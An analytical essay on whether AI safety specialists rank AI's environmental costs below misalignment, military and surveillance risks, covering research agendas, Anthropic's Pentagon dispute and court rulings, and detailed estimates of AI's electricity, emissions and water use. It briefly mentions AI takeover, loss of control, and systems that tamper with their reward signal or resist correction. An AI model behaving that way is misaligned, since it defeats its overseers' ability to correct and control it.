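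In his first lecture, Christiano said he thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during an AI takeover, or shortly afterwards if humanity was "unable to maintain a habitable environment". On this view, AI's gravest threat to the environment is the damage uncontrolled systems might do once people no longer make the decisions. A specialist who agrees could care a great deal about the environment and still work on alignment.

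### What Hinton and Bengio have said about climate change

In an interview with Reuters in May 2023, the same month as the extinction statement, Hinton called climate change a huge risk. He said he didn't want to tell anyone not to worry about it, but thought AI might turn out to be more urgent. He reasoned that the remedy for climate change is easy to state, which is to stop burning carbon, whereas nobody was sure what to do about AI.

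Hinton compared AI with climate change as a whole. AI causes only a small part of the world's emissions, so someone who ranks AI above all of climate change would presumably also rank it above the part that data centres cause. This is an inference, though, and a donor who puts tractability first could draw the opposite conclusion from Hinton's point about remedies.

Bengio has spent more time on the environment. He and Hassabis were among the co-authors of *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019), a long survey of ways AI could help cut emissions and adapt to a warmer world. In 2025, Bengio chaired the first *International AI Safety Report*, which has a chapter on environmental risks. The chapter is better evidence that a leading safety researcher has treated AI's own energy use and emissions as a risk worth reviewing, because the survey deals mostly with AI as a remedy. Bengio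 also signed the statements of 2023 and 2025 and the October 2026 letter, but they don't reflect his work on the environment.

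## What safety organisations study, fund and refuse to do

What AI safety specialists and their employers do is useful evidence of their priorities, though people also choose work that suits their training or that someone will pay for. Writing a research paper takes months, and a company that refuses a government's terms can lose a customer, whereas signing a statement takes a minute. Environmental costs hardly appear in the field's main research agendas. Anthropic accepted losing the US military as a customer rather than drop its two restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

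### What safety papers are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers to find out which risks safety research addresses. They searched two large academic indexes for papers containing a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and terms for the stages of a system's life, from design to removal. The search closed on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following related work from 11 influential papers. They then discarded papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't present safe algorithms as a motive, or were useful only for one narrow application.

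They sorted the risks into eight types, listed here from the most common to the least.

| Type of risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | An image classifier fails on blurred or mislabelled pictures |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell why a system reached its decision |
| System misspecification | Designers get the requirements wrong, or can't update the system when they change |
| Lack of control enforcement | An AI agent's goals differ from what people want |
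| Unsafe exploration | A robot does something dangerous while learning by trial and error |
| Adversarial attacks | An attacker poisons the training data |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | A system tampers with its own reward signal or resists correction |

Of the eight types, alignment belongs mainly to the fourth, and the papers that directly discuss extinction belong to the eighth. None of the types is about armed forces, authoritarian governments or the environment.

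The search terms explain some of this. The word "robust" brings in much work on noisy data, which many of the people doing it wouldn't call AI safety. A paper on the carbon footprint of training a model might not use any of the three search terms, and if it did, the reviewers would probably have discarded it because it wasn't motivated by making algorithms safe. The review was therefore very unlikely to find much environmental research, however much existed.

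Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh wanted to show that AI safety covers far more than human extinction, and they succeed for peer-reviewed work. But they concede that they missed much of the research that companies publish themselves, as well as the online forums where people worried about advanced AI develop many of their ideas. Their later comparison of safety papers with ethics papers is better evidence on how researchers treat environmental costs.

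People also disagree about what counts as AI safety research. The simplest definition is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that this definition conflicts with how the field's researchers and organisations tend to talk about their work. A study of data centre emissions would seem to count as safety research under the simple definition, and some people in the field argue that it should.

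### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from universities, AI developers, governments and civil society in 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on what safety researchers should study next. The meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). Its organisers drew on the International AI Safety Report and on earlier lists of priorities, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A subject missing from all of those lists would have been included only if someone at the meeting raised it.

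The 2025 agenda had three parts: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. A second meeting followed in May 2026, after which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, added a fourth part on helping society withstand the failures and misuse that developers don't prevent. They also translated the agenda into seven areas for policymakers:

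- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- child safety and sexual images made without consent
- mental health and consumer protection
- AI agents in the economy
- models that anyone can download and modify
- loss of control, including the use of AI to supervise other AI

The agenda does not list environmental costs, state surveillance or military use. Its stated scope probably explains why, since it covers technical research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" and leaves out research on policy. Moving a data centre to a cleaner grid doesn't make its models more trustworthy. The scope also excludes much of what could restrain a government that spies on its citizens, because the main remedies are legal. A belief that only catastrophes matter can't be the reason for these omissions, because the agenda does list chatbots that encourage vulnerable people's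 harmful beliefs.

Bengio and colleagues briefly mention some of the missing subjects. Their list of effects on society that researchers should measure includes privacy, inequality, market concentration, jobs, education and misinformation, but not energy or emissions. They also want simulations that would give early warning if general-purpose vision models made it easy for many people to misuse autonomous drones. They give far more attention to loss of control, which has its own policy area and its own section on risk assessment.

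### Recruitment and funding

People who join AI safety have often absorbed its priorities before they start work. In a 2024 study, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues traced how the field formed its views. According to a summary by CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, they concentrated on four activities: career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that the community's moral convictions and its claims to knowledge have merged, and that outsiders need to understand this to judge the claims. Its members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas reach people outside the community.

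A student might read on a forum that advanced AI could kill everyone, ask a careers adviser how to help, and enter an essay competition about the danger. Five years later, as an AI safety specialist, the same student might rank alignment first in a survey. That answer may be right, but the forum post influenced it, and a student more worried about water shortages would probably have gone into hydrology. Every field selects its members this way, so climate scientists presumably care more about the climate than chemists do.

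The careers adviser may well have come from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that grew out of effective altruism. It compares the world's problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how solvable they seem. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, chooses causes by almost the same criteria. For years 80,000 Hours has put the danger of AI systems seeking power at or near the top of its list. It also recommends work on preventing great-power war and AI-assisted seizures of power. It has ranked climate change lower. Its 2022 profile described climate change as a serious problem, but one that was very unlikely to cause extinction directly and already received far more money and attention than the top-ranked problems.

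Neglectedness can matter a lot in such a ranking. Suppose two problems are equally bad, and the world spends $1 billion a year on one and $100 million on the other. If each 1% increase in spending does the same amount of good on either problem, an extra $10 million does about ten times as much good on the second, because it raises spending there by 10% rather than 1%. The first problem would have to be ten times as bad for the two to be equally good places to give.

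However, the result depends on how a donor defines the problem. Climate change as a whole is a crowded field, but few people study AI's water use, so a donor who considered only that might call it neglected. The donor might also expect less benefit from funding it, because the problem is smaller.

A safety funder's grants are an uncertain guide to what specialists believe. Donors decide what the money is for, and applicants propose work they know how to do, which for most technical safety researchers means experiments on models. Environmental work on AI also has other sources of funding. Chipmakers and data centre operators spend money on efficiency because electricity is expensive, and engineering departments produce much of the academic research. A safety funder that gives nothing to such work may think it unimportant, or may think others are already paying for it.

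### Anthropic's refusal

Authoritarian and military uses of AI led to a much more public test of priorities. Anthropic had sold its Claude models to the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the department's head, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's Dario Amodei until 27 February to accept that wording. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives this chronology, drawing on a later court opinion.

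Amodei refused on 26 February. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives a different reason for each restriction.

Amodei argued that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could combine them into a full picture of every American's life. A contract that allowed any lawful use would therefore allow such surveillance.

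Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, mainly because current AI isn't reliable enough. Amodei wrote that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable. The department hadn't accepted the offer. The worry about reliability is close to a worry about alignment, since it is partly a fear that the system won't do what its commanders intend.

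The refusal covered only a small part of military work. Amodei supported using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital to defending democracy. The surveillance restriction protected people in the United States but allowed lawful foreign intelligence. The dispute is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic considers military use in general a grave danger. The company kept to its position under pressure, which is much better evidence that it considers two particular uses unacceptable. By Amodei's account, officials had threatened to remove Claude from their systems, to label the company a "supply chain risk", and to force it to drop the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats are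 contradictory, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

Anthropic has never made a similar refusal over environmental costs, but this does not show that it ranks them below these uses. A company can turn away a customer who wants to spy on citizens, but it buys the electricity for its data centres itself. The equivalent act would be to build less, which its rivals might not notice.

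### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI agreed terms with the department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that OpenAI shared both of Anthropic's limits and had added a third. It also says that OpenAI had told the government Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk. The two companies differed mostly over how to enforce the limits.

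| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control |
| Automated decisions | No separate limit in the dispute | No high-stakes decisions that require a human's approval |
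| Means of enforcement | Contract terms and restrictions built into Claude | Contract terms, filters run by OpenAI, use only through the cloud, and security-cleared staff |

OpenAI announced the clause on purchased data on 2 March, after publishing its original wording without it. The clause deals with the practice Amodei had described. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use its services.

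The weapons clause applies only where some rule already requires human control, so it might no longer forbid anything if the department dropped that rule. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes wouldn't loosen it. The published wording cites one directive by its date, January 2023, but the condition about human control has no date, so lawyers could argue over whether later changes affect it.

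OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, whereas its models run only in the cloud. This is plausible for a drone whose radio link an enemy could jam, but less convincing for software at a headquarters that picks targets and passes them to weapons in the field. The company says it can check for violations by running its own filters and keeping its engineers involved, but outsiders have to take this on trust, as The Intercept (2026) complained.

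### Staff letters and a resignation

Many employees, including some at rival companies, sided with Anthropic against the government. Staff at Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to keep refusing permission for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight" (quoted in Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). An early count by The Decoder found 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. By 10 March the total was close to 900, according to Fortune (2026). More than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits on its Gemini models. Employees of both companies later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity.

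Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics operations teams at OpenAI, resigned over the contract in early March. Oreskovic (2026) quotes Kalinowski as saying that AI "has an important role in national security". Kalinowski complained that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had "deserved more deliberation than they got". Kalinowski was not a researcher, though some early reports gave that impression, and The Decoder (2026) corrected its story on this point.

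The letters show what many AI workers were willing to sign, but they are only indirect evidence of what safety specialists think, because the press counts don't separate safety staff from everyone else. There is some sign that safety staff were on both sides. OpenAI said that its safety and alignment researchers, with security clearance, would help oversee the military work, while hundreds of people at OpenAI and Google were asking their employers to hold out. These positions aren't strictly opposed, since one researcher could join the project to enforce its limits while a colleague objected that the limits were too weak to be worth enforcing.

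### The court rulings

On 3 March, Hegseth formally found that the use of Claude presented a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), said the company would sue but offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the transition. He added that the label affected only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, so most customers could carry on as before.

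The government had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that officials had illegally punished the company for criticising them. She found that they wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" and had no real basis for believing that it would sabotage its model, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains that the order left the department free to choose another supplier, but didn't allow it to turn a contract disagreement into a wider campaign against the company.

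In the second case, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, upholding the exclusion by two votes to one under a broader 2018 law on supply chain security. That law covers the risk that somebody will "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, and the majority held that the motive doesn't matter. The judges accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions. But the company shapes Claude's behaviour through training, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

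Anthropic had argued that it has no "kill switch" to disable Claude remotely. The majority replied that the department would need new versions of Claude, which Anthropic would train. On this reasoning, the methods a developer uses to make a model refuse harmful requests can count as a security risk when the customer is the military, even though a company that takes alignment seriously could hardly avoid using them.

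The judges also considered officials' claim that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad, which made the officials doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had written in February that the company had never objected to particular military operations. But according to news reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had raised concerns with the contractor, Palantir, about the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

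Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deception and sabotage and doesn't cover a supplier that openly enforces limits on how customers may use its product. Bot Mutiny quotes a warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". If that is right, the ruling makes refusals like Anthropic's riskier for every company, and later silence from AI developers about military use will be weaker evidence of what they believe.

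Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

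## Measurements of AI's energy use, emissions and water use

AI used about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025 and caused about 0.16% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. These shares are calculated mostly from figures in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and demand. AI's share of electricity could nearly triple by 2030. The claim that AI does only minor environmental harm depends on numbers like these, and it is much easier to defend for the world as a whole than for the places where data centres cluster, because they can use 20% to 30% of all electricity there.

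### Electricity now and in 2030

The table gives electricity use in terawatt-hours (TWh). One terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit on a household bill.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 415 | 485 | 950 |
| AI-focused data centres | about 100 | about 150 | 465 |
| All data centres as a share of world electricity | 1.5% | 1.7% | about 3% |

AI-focused data centres are those with large numbers of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The IEA reports that their electricity consumption grew by 50% in 2025 and projects that it will more than triple to 465 TWh by 2030. The two earlier figures follow from these numbers. The world total for 2025, 28,600 TWh, comes from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*.

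The newest forecast is slightly higher, at roughly 1,000 TWh by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The forecast uses the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario, which assumes governments follow existing and planned policies.

The IEA bases its projections on how many servers manufacturers expect to ship, so it doesn't have to estimate how many questions people will ask chatbots. Its early 2025 forecast correctly predicted that year's growth. It now considers much faster growth before 2030 less likely, because memory chips are scarce, electrical transformers take two to three years to arrive and a grid connection can take five to ten years. Those limits will ease, and the IEA warns that consumption after 2030 could exceed its central projection.

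Data centres will account for just under 10% of the growth in the world's electricity demand up to 2030. Most of the rest will come from things like factories, air conditioning and electric cars.

Even the current figures are estimates, because companies disclose little. The IEA had to work out the electricity use of Amazon's data centres from the company's water figures.

### Top-down: from total electricity to AI's emissions

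A top-down calculation of AI's emissions multiplies the electricity used by all data centres by AI's share of it, then by the carbon intensity of the grid (the carbon dioxide released per kilowatt-hour). In 2025, data centres used 485 TWh, and AI's share was about 31%, or 150 TWh.

The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported that data centres were emitting 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, out of 41.6 billion tonnes worldwide. Dividing that by the 415 TWh they used in 2024 gives a carbon intensity of 0.43 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, AI's 150 TWh caused about 65 million tonnes of emissions, or 0.16% of the world total. The 465 TWh projected for 2030 would cause about 200 million tonnes, or 0.5% of today's total, if grids became no cleaner.

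In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA projects that emissions from data centres of every kind will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035. That would be about 2% of emissions from electricity generation and 0.8% of today's emissions from all sources. A year earlier, the IEA projected 300 million tonnes for 2035.

If AI's electricity use grows steadily from 150 to 465 TWh, its emissions from 2026 to 2030 will total about 670 million tonnes. At $200 of damage a tonne, that is about $134 billion, above the Delphi panel's $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe. A panellist who accepted the $200 figure could therefore have called an environmental catastrophe likely while expecting only the growth in the IEA's central projection. At $100 a tonne, the damage would stay below the threshold.

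The top-down method's 31% is only a rough estimate of AI's share, because conventional data centres also run some AI and AI-focused ones may do other work. The method also omits the electricity used by AI in phones, cars and robots. Using an average carbon intensity hides large differences between data centres, such as between one supplied by hydroelectric dams and one with on-site gas turbines. Companies may report lower emissions than the average implies, because data centre operators have signed contracts for renewable power equal to almost half of the sector's consumption.

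The largest omission from a calculation based on electricity bills may be the impact of making the hardware. *The Environmental Impacts of AI*, by Luccioni, Trevelin and Mitchell, counts environmental impacts from the extraction of raw materials onwards, including the manufacture of chips and servers. Even if making the equipment emitted as much carbon dioxide as running it, AI's share of world emissions in 2025 would have been about 0.3%.

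### Bottom-up: from one query to the total

A bottom-up calculation of AI's energy use multiplies the energy per query by the number of queries, then adds the energy used for training. Several companies have now published figures for energy per query. Google reports that the median text prompt to its Gemini model uses 0.24 watt-hours, and OpenAI puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. Researchers at Microsoft estimated a median of 0.34 watt-hours for very large models, which is about what a 10-watt LED bulb uses in two minutes.

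In one example, the IEA uses deliberately high assumptions of 1 watt-hour per query, to cover some heavier tasks, and 10 billion queries a day, about four times the number ChatGPT was receiving in mid-2025. This comes to about 3.65 TWh a year.

The 3.65 TWh excludes training. *What about the environmental impacts of AI?*, from the AI safety website AISafety.info, assumes that training a popular model takes about as much computing as running it, which doubles the figure to 7.3 TWh. This may also be too high, since the IEA finds that running models now takes far more energy than training them.

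The top-down estimate for the same year was 150 TWh, about twenty times as much.

### Why the two results are so far apart

Part of the explanation is that other AI tasks can use far more energy than a typical text query. The IEA estimates that a mid-sized model uses 0.05 watt-hours to generate a short piece of text, while an AI agent that reasons through a task in several steps uses about 50, a thousand times as much. These estimates are rough because they cover only the main chips and come from models that companies haven't tuned for commercial use. A high-resolution image can take ten times as much energy as a text query, and a video hundreds or thousands of times as much.

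Google's figure is also a median, so it doesn't reflect how much energy the most energy-intensive prompts use. If 99 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and one uses 50, the median is 0.24 watt-hours but the average is 0.74. Only the average gives the right total when multiplied by the number of prompts.

Agents alone probably can't explain the gap. At 50 watt-hours per task, people would have had to start nearly 8 billion agent tasks a day in 2025 to account for it, about one per person on Earth. The rest of the electricity must have gone to a mix of video and images, training, business software, and AI built into services such as search and recommendations. The IEA complains that none of the companies publishing per-query figures has said how it will divide its planned computing capacity among these uses. Until they do, outsiders can't check the bottom-up total.

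Per-query figures also go out of date quickly. Google reported that the energy used by a typical prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025. The IEA says that, across the industry, the energy needed for a given AI task has lately been falling at least tenfold every year. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If every task needed a tenth of the energy and total consumption still rose by half, the amount of work must have grown fifteenfold. When greater efficiency increases use so much that total consumption rises, economists call it the Jevons paradox.

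Neither method covers the effects of what people do with AI, which could be larger than those of the data centres. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth due to AI could raise the world's energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. It also estimates that known uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save 13 exajoules a year by then. That is about 3% of the energy that consumers and businesses use, and nearly four times the electricity that all data centres are expected to use in 2030. But the IEA found that energy companies often lack the skills and data to achieve this saving. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found that only 11% of environmental studies of AI cover these wider effects, while 72% concentrate on energy use and carbon dioxide.

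### The AISafety.info estimate

AISafety.info, whose contributors want to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, concluded that as of early 2025 AI's environmental impacts were "small at the individual level and moderate at the global level", and expected the global impacts to grow.

It estimated that each query used 0.3 watt-hours of energy and 2 millilitres of water, and emitted 0.2 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. It calculated that an average American who asked ChatGPT 10,000 extra questions a day, or one about every 8 seconds, would add about 5% to their carbon footprint and 2% to their water use. The companies' later figures of 0.24 and 0.34 watt-hours support the energy estimate, at least for ordinary chat.

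AISafety.info supports its estimate with a weaker argument based on prices. Users pay much less than a cent for a page of text, so the electricity and water used to produce it can't cost more than a cent. But at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a cent buys 100 watt-hours, over 300 times the estimate. The argument also fails if a company sells its answers at a loss.

Agents are the main reason to reconsider whether an individual's AI energy use is small. At the IEA's figure of 50 watt-hours each, 60 agent tasks a day would use 3 kilowatt-hours, as much as 10,000 typed questions. Nobody types that many questions in a day, but a programmer running several agents could plausibly reach 60 tasks. AISafety.info similarly said that individual use might need reassessing if models that reason at length became common.

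Its figures for AI's share of global data centre energy are out of date. It cited one estimate of under 2.5% for 2023 and another of 2% for early 2024, rising to perhaps 7% by 2025. The IEA's figures imply about 31% for 2025, although the sources may define AI computing differently.

AISafety.info also quoted a figure of about 1% for data centres' share of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, more than double what the IEA's estimate implies. The two errors partly cancel out. Multiplying 1% by a share of 2% to 7% gives 0.02% to 0.07% of world emissions for AI, while the top-down calculation above, which uses newer data, gives 0.16%, at least twice as much. "Moderate" is still a fair description of 0.16%, and may even overstate it. AISafety.info was clearly right to predict growth.

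### The dispute over personal footprints

Masley's *AI and the environment* collects a long series of posts arguing that using AI isn't bad for the environment, some of them written for people who feel uneasy about using ChatGPT. Those readers need a per-query figure. Someone who gives up ten questions a day saves about 1 kilowatt-hour a year, roughly what a kettle uses in half an hour of boiling. AISafety.info points out that one of the articles used an old estimate of 4 watt-hours per query, which made every result about ten times too high and, if anything, understated Masley's case.

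Critics object to measuring AI's environmental impact by individual user. They argue that countries cut emissions by changing how they generate power and what they allow companies to build, and that calculating the impact of one person's chats makes the problem look like a matter of private conscience. A joint statement published by EPIC, an American privacy group, instead addresses AI as an industry and says AI systems are "driving up emissions and locking in reliance on fossil fuels" and using up water, land and raw materials.

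The arithmetic partly supports the critics. If AI had a billion users in 2025, its 150 TWh came to 150 kWh per user, of which ten chats a day account for about 1 kWh. Almost all of the electricity went to uses that a per-query calculation leaves out, including training models that the user may never have heard of. A government that refuses a permit for a new gas plant might save much more of it than a person who stops chatting.

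But changing the unit doesn't necessarily make the harm large. A user's full share of 150 kilowatt-hours would produce about 65 kilograms of carbon dioxide a year, less than 0.5% of an average American's footprint by AISafety.info's figures. Masley also defends data centres themselves and considers them especially bad targets for people who want to protect the environment.

The critics have a stronger case about growth. A gas plant built for a data centre in 2027 could run for decades, however the energy use per query changes, so planners have more reason to look at the industry's total emissions than at any one person's share. But that total is well under 1% of world emissions, and would remain so in 2035 under the IEA's projection.

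### Power grids and electricity prices

Data centres use 1.5% to 2% of the world's electricity, but the IEA puts their share at 20% to 30% in some of the states, regions and cities where they cluster. AI is likely to make the clustering more noticeable. The agency examined 21 very large AI data centres planned or under construction in the United States. Each will use as much electricity as 600,000 to 5 million households, and 19 of them are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

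Grid operators have received requests for far more power than they can supply. In the Canadian province of Alberta, requests from data centres totalled 16 gigawatts, more than the province's peak demand, and the operator temporarily capped new connections at 1.2 gigawatts. According to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, 140 proposed data centres in the UK could need 50 gigawatts, about 5 gigawatts more than the country's current peak demand. Most of the proposed data centres may never be built, because developers often apply in several places for one project. This is why the queue of large users in Texas grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 in January 2026, when the state's record demand was 85.

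AI's effect on electricity prices is less clear than its strain on the grid. The IEA compared markets between 2019 and 2024 and found only a weak relationship between growth in electricity demand and changes in retail prices. American states where demand grew faster generally didn't have larger price rises. A data centre that runs steadily can lower prices where there is spare capacity, because it helps pay for power plants and cables that would otherwise sit idle. But state averages can hide sharp increases near clusters of data centres, and most of the AI boom came at the end of the period.

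Evidence that data centres affect electricity prices is stronger in the region served by PJM, the grid operator whose territory includes Virginia's "Data Centre Alley". PJM holds auctions to set what power plants are paid to be available in future years. In the two latest auctions, the price reached the legal maximum, and the market's independent monitor named expected demand from data centres as a key reason. Delays in connecting new plants and changes to the auction rules also contributed. In Texas, by contrast, prices for electricity to be delivered up to 2030 are fairly flat, which suggests that traders expect supply to keep up with demand.

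Households may also pay more because of how regulators divide grid costs. If a data centre reserves a large connection and uses only part of it, other customers may end up paying for cables that nobody needs. If it generates its own power, fewer customers share the cost of the public grid. Regulation can prevent much of this, and so can data centres that adjust their demand. The IEA calculates that existing grids could absorb all the data centres expected by 2035 if those centres could cut their demand for 0.1% to 1% of the year (9 to 88 hours). Operators have little incentive to do so, since electricity costs much less than leaving expensive chips idle.

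### Local air and water

Some developers don't want to wait for a grid connection and are building gas-fired generators next to their data centres. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such generation by 2030, mostly in the United States. Burning gas produces carbon dioxide, which has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, and nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs of people nearby. LSE's *What direct risks does AI pose to the climate and environment* lists air pollution, heavy water use and the mining of critical minerals among AI's direct risks. Figures for AI's share of world greenhouse gas emissions don't measure these three.

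Data centres use water mainly for cooling, by letting it evaporate, and the power stations that supply them use more. AISafety.info puts the worldwide total at around 500 billion litres a year, about 0.02% of the fresh water people withdraw from rivers, lakes and the ground. If water use grew as fast as electricity use, the share would reach roughly 0.05% by 2030, with AI accounting for part of it.

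The water figures are much less reliable than the electricity figures. Dividing 500 billion litres by the 415 TWh that data centres used in 2024 gives 1.2 litres per kilowatt-hour, but AISafety.info's figure of 2 millilitres for a query of 0.3 watt-hours gives nearly 7. The two may count different kinds of water use, or one may be wrong. There is little research on the subject, and Luna Carmeno and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of environmental studies of AI deal with water.

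Even at the lower rate, AI data centres can strain a town's water supply while using a tiny share of the world's water. The smallest of the 21 American AI data centres has a capacity of 600 megawatts. Running at 80% of that, it would account for about 14 million litres a day, as much as 46,000 people using 300 litres each. Some of that water would be used at power stations, perhaps far away. The rest would come from local supplies, which could leave a town in a dry region short of water even if there is plenty elsewhere.

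## Arguments for and against ranking environmental costs lower

AI causes well under 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, but that figure alone isn't enough to rank environmental costs among AI's dangers. People who rank these costs low argue that misalignment, war and entrenched tyranny could do far greater, permanent damage, and that hardly anyone works to prevent them. They also argue that governments already know how to clean up data centres, that safety specialists know little about energy or water, and that AI may end up cutting emissions. Critics dispute each of these reasons, and some rank environmental costs first.

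### Larger and permanent harms

80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, makes the argument from scale in *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024). It puts the chance that climate change directly causes human extinction below 1 in 1,000,000, and thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century could plausibly be a single-digit or even double-digit percentage. It still expects climate change to cause many millions of avoidable deaths.

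The case for ranking environmental costs lower is stronger because some of the other harms could be permanent. Humanity can't recover from extinction, and a government with complete surveillance might be able to stop every attempt to remove it, whereas people can rebuild after a flood.

Environmental damage can be permanent too. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) says it "epitomizes irreversibility", because carbon stays in the atmosphere for centuries and the climate has tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change such as the melting of an ice sheet can't be stopped. It argues that AI's contribution to climate change should count as a systemic risk under the European Union's AI Act.

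That correction is fair, but irreversible harms vary greatly in size. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimates that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. At that rate, the roughly 670 million tonnes that AI may emit between 2026 and 2030 would add 0.0003°C. Those tonnes might be the ones that tip an ice sheet, but so might any other 670 million tonnes, an amount the world emits every six days.

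Climate change could also help start a war between great powers. 80,000 Hours accepts this but argues that people who fear such a war can usually do more by working directly on preventing it.

### Few people and little money

The world spends about $1.3 trillion a year on climate change, nearly twice as much as in 2019/20. By contrast, 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* estimates that only a few thousand people work on major risks from AI. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees. The first people to work on a problem tend to find the easiest improvements, so the 100th person usually achieves more than the 100,000th.

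The comparison with the Nature Conservancy is a little unfair, since a charity that protects forests and rivers isn't mainly trying to regulate data centres. AI safety is also becoming less neglected. 80,000 Hours counted about 300 people working on it in 2022, and a 2025 analysis counted 1,100, even though it included only organisations that describe their work as AI safety.

Critics within effective altruism object that neglectedness measures how much effort a problem already receives, not how much more it needs. Climate change receives a lot of funding, but the IPCC has called for three to six times the present amount, which implies a shortfall of at least $2.5 trillion a year.

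80,000 Hours agrees that climate change should get more money, but it asks where one more person would do the most good. Even if climate change has a large funding shortfall, that person may do more good working on a problem that almost nobody has noticed.

### Clean power, carbon prices and planning rules

Nobody knows how to guarantee that a highly capable AI system will do what people want, but engineers know how to run a data centre without burning coal. Britain cut the carbon intensity of its electricity by about 70% in a decade. A data centre in Poland would cause about 13 times the carbon dioxide emissions of the same data centre in France, where electricity is much cleaner.

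Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, tested how much clean grids would reduce emissions from AI data centres. They compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres, identified those that probably specialise in AI, and combined those centres' expansion plans with forecasts for each region's grid. Under current policies, emissions from the AI data centres rise from 20.4 million tonnes in 2024 to 68.7 million in 2030. If grids follow a path to net zero by 2050, the 2030 figure falls to 48.3 million. These totals are lower than those implied by the IEA, probably because they include only sites the researchers could identify.

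Clean grids would therefore prevent about 30% of the emissions in 2030, but emissions would still be more than twice the 2024 level. Developers are also bypassing the grid with their own gas turbines, which they can install within weeks. Xie and colleagues found that, even on the net-zero path, on-site generation in the United States would add more emissions than all the AI data centres in other countries produce.

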